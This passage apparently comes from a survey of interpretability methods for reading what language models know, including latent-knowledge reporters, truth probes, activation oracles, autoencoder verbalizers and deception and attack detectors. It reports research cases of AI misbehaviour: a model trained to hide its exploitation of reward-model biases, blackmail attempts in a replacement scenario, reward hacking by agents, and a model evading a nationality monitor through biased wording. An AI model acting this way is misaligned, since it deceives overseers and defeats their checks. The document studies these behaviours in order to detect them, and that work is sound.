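*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. A second model learns to predict how people would rate that footage, and the system chooses the plan with the best predicted rating.

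Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without computing that something would happen to the camera. Christiano and colleagues use the term latent knowledge for information that the predictor has computed but that its output doesn't show. Extra cameras would help only until some plan defeated those too, so Christiano and colleagues would like to get the information from the predictor.

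They therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The other, a human simulator, uses only the footage and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

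| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly | a crooked photograph | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage perfectly | the diamond | no | yes |

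Only the first three cases can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters get them right. The reporters therefore have the same loss, and the data give no reason to prefer the translator. If the people who write the labels sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

Activation oracles are reporters of this kind, since researchers train them on questions with known answers and hope they generalise. If an oracle recovers the text from the activations and then answers as any reader of the text would, it is close to a human simulator.

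The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu did this work, later ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that uses pairs of situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and the camera has been hacked in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. Sion's matched pairs of symbolic worlds rely on the same logic. But a reporter might earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant difference in the predictor's state, so a changed answer isn't necessarily correct.

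A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, sets a narrower goal. The method only has to separate predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it merely appears to, rather than answer questions in general.

### What feedback on answers can't settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They first distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer about some variable Y is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the network itself considers most probable. Formally, y is an honest answer if

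P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other possible value ŷ

where o is the information available to the network and P stands for the network's own probabilities. If these make it 70% likely that the diamond is safe, "yes" is honest even if a thief has taken it. A faithful readout has to be honest in this sense, just as a faithful readout of BERT would report "verb" when BERT has misread a noun.

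Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the network's probabilities, so they reward answers that seem true to them. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the network can learn to predict, every network that performs optimally across all conditions simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest network or one that simulates the evaluator.

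The example given for the second result is a network that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. If a human engineer labels the training examples perfectly, predicting "correct" and predicting "the engineer would call this correct" earn the same reward. The two predictions differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where an honest answer would be most useful.

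The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that training doesn't favor any network over others that do equally well on the training data, and it concludes only that a dishonest one is possible. Real training does favor some networks, for instance those whose functions are simple or easy to reach from the starting weights. Christiano and colleagues thought that translating what the predictor has already worked out might be the most natural way to answer. But they considered several ways to encourage this and found a counterexample to each.

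Friedl and colleagues also assume that the network and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the network had no variable for "the diamond", it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer about it.

The theorem covers training that depends only on a network's behaviour. Activations could in principle distinguish a translator from a simulator, because the two compute their answers differently, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. However, a network trained against a readout can learn to satisfy it while keeping the property it was meant to detect.

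### Searching for truth without labels

A truth probe trained on human labels has the same problem as the reporter, because the labels record what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

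1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Is Mars a planet? Yes" and "Is Mars a planet? No".
2. Run the language model on both and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
4. Train a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

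The probe minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that output 0.5 for everything would otherwise have a perfect score. The table shows some possible outputs for the question about Mars.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
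| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss even though they give opposite answers. CCS can at best sort the statements into two groups, and someone has to decide which group contains the true statements.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a more serious objection: many properties other than truth satisfy the same conditions. Let g be any yes-or-no property of a question, with the value 1 or 0, and suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. Then

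loss = (g − g)² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0

Suppose every prompt mentions what someone called Alice thinks the answer is. A probe that outputs Alice's opinion has zero CCS loss, whether or not she is right. A probe that outputs what most people would say also has zero loss, so CCS does not rule out the human simulator.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and all of them have zero loss. With a few hundred questions and activations with several thousand coordinates, a linear probe can usually come close to nearly any assignment, though it can't produce every one in general.

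In practice, the property CCS finds therefore depends on what stands out in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that step 3 removes the most salient difference between the two versions, and that CCS implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is the model's knowledge. If the model represents Alice's opinion more prominently than the facts, the probe may well learn her opinion.

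### Truth directions that follow the role

Even a probe that tracks the truth when researchers fit it may stop doing so later in the same conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and saved the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then learned to give factual answers a high score φ and false answers a low one. The summary measure is

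margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

A positive margin means that the probe mostly separates the answers correctly. A negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

In the first test, the user told the model to answer falsely by announcing that it was "opposite day", and the script then showed the model answering two questions wrongly. The margin for new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B as well. The probe had apparently learned something like "the answer that is called for here", which in ordinary conversations is also the factual answer.

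Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day examples in the training data, labelled with the real facts. The resulting direction tracked the facts even when the model was supposed to invert its answers. They then replayed two longer conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered questions correctly in each context.

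| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The refitted probe followed the same pattern as the answers. Its margin for general facts stayed positive in both conversations, but its margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative. A monitor that used this probe to catch false statements about chakras would have classed them as true. Testing the probe on well-known facts partway through a conversation, an obvious precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

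Lampinen and colleagues think the flip is more likely to reflect the role the model is playing than a change in what it believes. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed it, presumably because a story doesn't cast the model as someone who believes the story. When a final turn told the model that it had been under evaluation, and the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered. Changes this quick are hard to explain as a lasting change in stored knowledge.

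Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but a live version of the one about consciousness had a similar effect. The flip also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, but hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version.

CCS was no more robust. Of 100 probes trained with it, 70 classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy when there was no conversation. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

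The study covers only a few conversations, and its "factual" answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra results are more convincing than the consciousness results. The probe reads the activation after the answer is in the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses this direction to choose an answer. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. After the conversation about chakras, this steering made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, but after the conversation about consciousness it still made "yes" more likely.

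### What post-training adds to the lens

A chat model's most common role is the assistant, which it learns in post-training, the stage after the initial training on text prediction. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare a production Claude model with the base model it came from. In one prompt, the user has taken some Tylenol and writes that the pain is gone. The researchers read the activations at the word "is", before the user had asked anything.

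| Dose | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, a standard dose | "pain", "now", "feels" | "safely", "safe", "maximum" |
| 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

Both models gave similar replies, but the post-trained model represented the assistant's assessment while still processing the user's message. The base model tended to do so only in the reply. The same was true of nine messages that mentioned a death in passing, where the lens showed words such as "sorry" and "grief".

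The lens also shows departures from the assistant's usual behaviour. When the post-trained model had to play another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn, but they never did in the base model on the same transcripts. An auditor who saw "fictional" there might suspect that the model had recognised a test, but the model may only be playing a part.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found questions that have no generally accepted answer but on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference. They then began the model's reply with the option it didn't prefer. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens, much more than in the base model or when the reply began with the preferred option. The model's output showed almost no sign of this conflict. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had been given, and in 11%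 it stopped.

Gurnee and colleagues' most speculative result comes from telling models not to think about a concept. The concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway, in both the base and post-trained models. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own failure. But the model almost never succeeded, so there were hardly any successful trials to compare, and the words could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

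Developers can also change what the lens shows by training a model on what it would say if interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles that applied to the situation. When they then tested it without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens more often, and its behaviour improved. The table gives dishonesty scores from 0 to 1 on two tests. In the first, the model reports on a software bug that an agent planted and pretended to find. In the second, it answers questions in a professional role that comes with secret instructions to mislead.

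| Test | Original model | Same, ethics words removed | After reflection training | Same, ethics words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Secret instructions to mislead | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the lens vectors for these words undid most of the improvement on the first test and part of the improvement on the second, so the new lens content affected behaviour. Without that experiment, finding "honestly" in the lens would have been weak evidence of honesty, because the training had taught the model to produce such words.

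### Readers with the same blind spot

In the original tests of activation oracles on the game Taboo, researchers built the oracle from a model that had no secret word and used it to read one that did. An auditor who suspects a model may not have a clean version of it to build an oracle from. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested what happens when the oracle is trained on the activations of a model that already has the secret.

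The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it, then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. When the copies were fine-tuned only on this game, the oracles were worse at reading the copy they were trained on than at reading the others.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
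|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The gaps were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word, which all the oracles found harder to read.

The blind spot was specific to the word. The researchers also trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

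The information seems to have reached the oracle but been lost before it produced an answer. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the right word rose again. The failing oracles often put a high probability on a wrong word, so checking whether repeated samples agree, which helps with other oracles, would probably not reveal this error.

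Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect in models with no secret to keep, so the oracle need not have learned secrecy. They used small OLMo 2 models that openly displayed one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They tested seven versions of each, trained by different methods. An oracle built from one of the Italian-food models was consistently worse at detecting that preference than an oracle built from an ordinary model, whichever version it read, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well. An oracle built from a submarine model was worse at detecting the submarine fixation but not the food preference.

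Their explanation starts by splitting each activation into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation and δ(x) is the part specific to the text x. The questions in an oracle's training are about the text, so the right answers depend only on δ(x), and the oracle learns to ignore μ. If the model has a quirk that leaves some trace in every activation, no training answer depends on that trace, so the oracle learns to ignore it too. An oracle trained on an ordinary model doesn't learn to ignore the direction of that trace, because in an ordinary model the direction is active only when the text is about Italian food, and then it helps with the answer.

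This explanation fits the results for food and submarines better than inherited secrecy does. It may not explain all of the Taboo results, where even oracles trained on a different secret word did worse than those trained on the original model. Fornasiere and colleagues saw a similar drop when they repeated the Taboo experiment on Gemma 2 9B. They suggest that the habit of keeping a secret, which all the Taboo models share, may be responsible.

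The finding matters most for behaviour that a model learns gradually or during its initial training, since no earlier version will be free of it. Fornasiere and colleagues call their experiments a worst case, because their models expressed the quirks fully before the oracle's training began. They recommend that future studies also report how well an oracle performs when it is trained from the model it has to read.

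### Whether rewarding reconstruction makes a reader honest

Natural language autoencoders also start from copies of the model they read, but their training rewards descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this gives them an advantage over asking the model a question, because the model's answer is only useful if the model is honest. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, does best by describing as much of the activation as it can. They write that verbalizers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest".

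Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one encouraging test of this. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their verbalizer from this model and trained it on ordinary text. They then tried it on nine prompts, some of which were general audit questions, such as "What is your hidden goal?", while others invited the biased behaviour, such as a request for an omelette recipe. The verbalizer's descriptions generally mentioned reward-model biases more often as training went on, with an unexplained spike around the midpoint. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the biases. Any habit of concealment the verbalizer started with did not prevent these reports.

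Because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model, it had also learned about the Oxford study and might have mentioned it from memory without finding it in the activation. The difference between layers is some evidence against this. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not reward models, and earlier work had also found no sign of the reward-model concept at later layers. If the mentions had come purely from memory, they would probably have appeared at both layers.

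Fornasiere and colleagues' explanation of the blind spot implies a limit to the argument from reconstruction. The reconstructor ends with a learned affine map, which can add the same constant vector to every prediction. If a motive contributes the same vector to all of a model's activations, the reconstructor can supply that vector without the description, so mentioning the motive doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward. The reward therefore favours reporting only what varies from one activation to another. The concealed motive in Haiku 3.5 probably did vary, since mentions of it were most frequent at the token that opens the assistant's turn. A goal that was equally active everywhere would be much easier to miss, and comparing the activations with those from an earlier version of the model could reveal it only if that version didn't already have the goal.

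## Tests of readouts where the answer is known or controlled

Researchers could check their probes on Othello-GPT because the moves of a game determine the colour of every disc. They have no comparable way to establish what a language model believes or intends. The transcript contains only what the model wrote, and checking one readout against another helps only if one of them is already trustworthy. Researchers instead train a property into a model and see whether a readout finds it, or change the model's situation in a way that should shift the property and see whether the readout shifts too.

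### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to detecting deception is a lack of labelled examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires transcripts that are clearly deceptive in this sense and others that are clearly honest.

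A false statement isn't enough to show that a model is trying to mislead, because it may be only a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes tactics when the owner looks sceptical. With a language model, one could vary the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party is likely to believe.

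Some cases are hard to classify even when the whole training process is known. In one experiment, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

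Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would count this as dishonest, although it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It rarely guessed this for prompts from real applications. They caution that the question itself may have raised the suspicion.

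A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, but it almost always dropped the characters it played in MASK when told to stop role-playing. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie, but it may be an honest report of a belief that the prompt created.

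Labels taken from the model's written reasoning avoid some of this ambiguity, since a model that writes out a plan to deceive is easy to classify. But all the deceptive examples would then contain words about deceiving, and a detector could score well by picking up those words. It might fail on deception the model never writes about, where an activation readout would be most useful.

### Benchmarks for locating variables

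Benchmarks are easier to build for properties that researchers can define and change. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is one such benchmark, with four tasks, five models and two tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains how a later competition scored the tracks.

In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes or rank the network's components by their importance to a task. The organisers measure how much of the network's behaviour each circuit preserves, plot this against circuit size and take the area under the curve. A method does well if small circuits preserve most of the behaviour. In the other track, entrants specify where the network stores a variable and how to extract it. The organisers change the variable there and check whether the output changes as expected.

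Mueller and colleagues found that DAS, which learns the directions to swap, was best at locating variables. The features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be meaningful units, were no better than the raw coordinates of the activation. In the later competition, entries that used nonlinear maps did substantially better still.

That last gain is hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues found that a powerful nonlinear map can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm, so some of the improvement may come from computation in the map. The score also counts any intervention that produces the expected output as a success, and Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways that an intervention can do so through the wrong mechanism.

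### A planted objective

Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to secretly exploit reward-model biases, so its objective is known. Its training documents describe an invented study that lists 52 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending a doctor. The researchers trained the model to act on 47 of them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could question the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it repeatedly added chocolate.

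Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the language autoencoder but no training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Those without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The autoencoder clearly helped, but agents using it still failed at least 85% of the time on a model whose objective affected dozens of behaviours.

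The language autoencoder also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data. But it gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents about the invented study. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than the agents with all the data, which mostly looked for the cause in the later stages of training. The language autoencoder mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't help them find many more of the odd behaviours.

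Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from an earlier study's rubric and added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's activations, which the old rubric had undervalued. They then adjusted the grader until it matched their judgements on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it makes the win rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

The Jacobian lens also showed traces of the objective. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it at the start of the model's responses, and "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither at the same positions in the trained model.

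However, planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. The outside reviewer of the Jacobian lens work suspects that training a model on a narrow subject makes it represent that subject almost everywhere. Results from another deliberately trained model support this suspicion. Its developers trained it on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens output. These words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had learned to cheat. They became more common with reinforcement learning and less common after safety training, so the lens reflected some of the later changes. But no one could have told from the words alone whether the model had a habit of cheating or had only been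 trained on documents about it.

Using one readout to grade another has limits too. Gurnee and colleagues tested auditing agents on 18 claims about Opus 4.6, taking the correct answers from the language autoencoder study. One claim was that the model represented a user as Russian before any Russian cue appeared in the text. The Jacobian lens showed no sign of this, so the agent using it rejected the claim and was marked wrong. The lens may have missed the representation, or the answer key may be wrong.

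### Changing how much a situation looks like a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken Opus 4.6's belief that it is being tested, because nobody had trained the model to hold a particular belief about this that a readout could be checked against. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a grader found that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

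This rule makes the measure very sensitive to rare errors. If each description has a probability q of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the proportion of transcripts wrongly counted as aware is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

With q at 0.1%, this is already about 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude Code, a coding assistant, to estimate the actual noise. The measure flagged two of them (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

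Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The results for the two coding tests are well above the noise. A result just over 5% is less convincing, because with 2 flags in 50 transcripts the true noise rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%.

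In another manipulation, the researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. In the last, they had Claude rewrite evaluation prompts to look more like real use. For instance, Claude turned a chemistry question in exam format into a message from someone who had just run the experiment.

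Gurnee and colleagues repeated all three comparisons using the Jacobian lens. Their score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens, minus the average for 100 unrelated words.

| Change | Language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations | 12 of 16 above Claude Code sessions, 10 of 16 above claude.ai conversations |
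| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | moved as expected on all 6 evaluations | moved as expected on all 6 |
| More realistic prompts | equal or lower on all 11, several within noise | lower on all 11, significantly on 8 |

Each comparison has a weakness. Evaluations and realistic rewrites differ in their wording, so a verbalizer could recognise and name a benchmark's format from an activation even if the model had drawn no conclusion about being tested. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but adds a direction associated with testing to the activations, and a verbalizer might simply describe that direction. Still, the agreement across all three comparisons is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something to do with tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions, because a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability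 to being tested.

The measure also missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. In the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the language autoencoder flagged one. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions showed no sign of the model's awareness even at tokens right next to its written suspicion, and sampling more tokens wouldn't fix that. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, gave the blackmail evaluation one of its highest scores.

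Beliefs about evidence are easier to check, because their effect on a forecast is visible. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompts and measured how much its forecasts changed. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the written reasoning didn't change to reflect it. Across cases, the size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the change in the reasoning and 0.57 with the change in a probe's output. The probe also predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. However, when the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, the reasoning concealed its influence much less often, in only 2.9% of cases.

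### Removing the idea of a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, removing that recognition should change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six versions of the blackmail scenario. They removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from the model's activations and sampled 30 responses to each version. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

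The reviewer of this work objects that the edit may have mainly affected which words the model wrote, since removing a word's lens vector makes the model less likely to write that word. If the model never writes "this is clearly a test", it can't reason from that sentence, so its behaviour could change even if the edit left its initial judgement of the situation intact.

The reviewer still thinks the edit probably had some effect beyond this, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 responses that didn't mention a test. At the edited model's rate of 7%, about four of those responses would have included an attempt. This is suggestive, though the responses that mention a test may differ from the others in other ways. A good control would block the same words in the output without changing the activations. If blackmail rose just as much, the edit would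 be weak evidence about what the model had recognised internally.

### Baselines that use only the text

A readout can pass a test with known labels by picking up a clue in the text. Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't fully rule this out, since training may make the clue easier to extract. Researchers also need to know how accurately they could predict the labels without the information the readout is supposed to use.

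In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested probes for hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions from supplied documents. A hallucination here is an answer that the documents don't support, so detecting one should require the documents. Magata and Shimomura ran the model on prewritten answers with the question and documents, with the question only, and with neither.

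On questions about long financial documents, a probe given the full input scored 0.97 on AUPRC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above the rest. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of that improvement over the baseline. If half the answers were positive cases, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer-only score about 0.88. In another dataset, where a language model had written the false answers, the answer alone did nearly as well as the full input, presumably because the false answers had a recognisable style. The answer alone was much less predictive on a set of short answers written by people.

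A dataset's composition can provide another shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, then a leading detector, on a dataset that mixes three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinates far more often on one of them, writing text from structured data, than on the other two. They compared ReDeEP with a rule that labels every answer in that task a hallucination and every other answer correct.

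| Task | Answers with hallucinations | ReDeEP, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Task rule, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from data | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| All three together | not applicable | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP's overall score is higher than its score on any single task. This is possible because the overall score also includes comparisons between answers from different tasks, and a detector can get many of those right just by identifying the task. The rule, which only identifies the task, scores nearly as high overall as ReDeEP. A linear probe could identify the data-writing task perfectly from the activations, so this shortcut was available.

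The detectors performed close to randomly when Dubanowska and colleagues tested them on a different dataset, SQuAD. The linear probe's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and ReDeEP's fell to 0.52. These detectors hadn't found a general signal of hallucination, though networks may still contain one. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on the training set and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning.

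### Probes on Gemini

The same problem matters in deployment, where users write prompts unlike those in the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Labels are much easier to get for this than for deception, because security experts can judge the request itself. The probe also only has to find a reliable sign of an attack, and doesn't have to show what Gemini uses that information for.

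The hardest change was from short prompts to very long ones. A standard linear probe scores each token's activation xⱼ and averages over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

If an attacker hides a 100-token request in a million tokens of harmless code, the request makes up only 0.01% of a probe's average over all tokens, so the score hardly changes. Using the highest token score instead prevents this dilution, but among a million tokens, a harmless one is likely to score highly by chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

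| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Highest token, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

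The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The last column combines all nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, since nearly all users are harmless. The selected probe's error was close to that of a language model that reads the whole prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, sending only uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

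An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked well, but training it took 22 times the resources. None of the methods solved the problem of deliberately disguised attacks. When another model rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes on Gemini, where a model that reads the text can check some of the probes' decisions.

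### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) applied probes to the behaviour of AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying an answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

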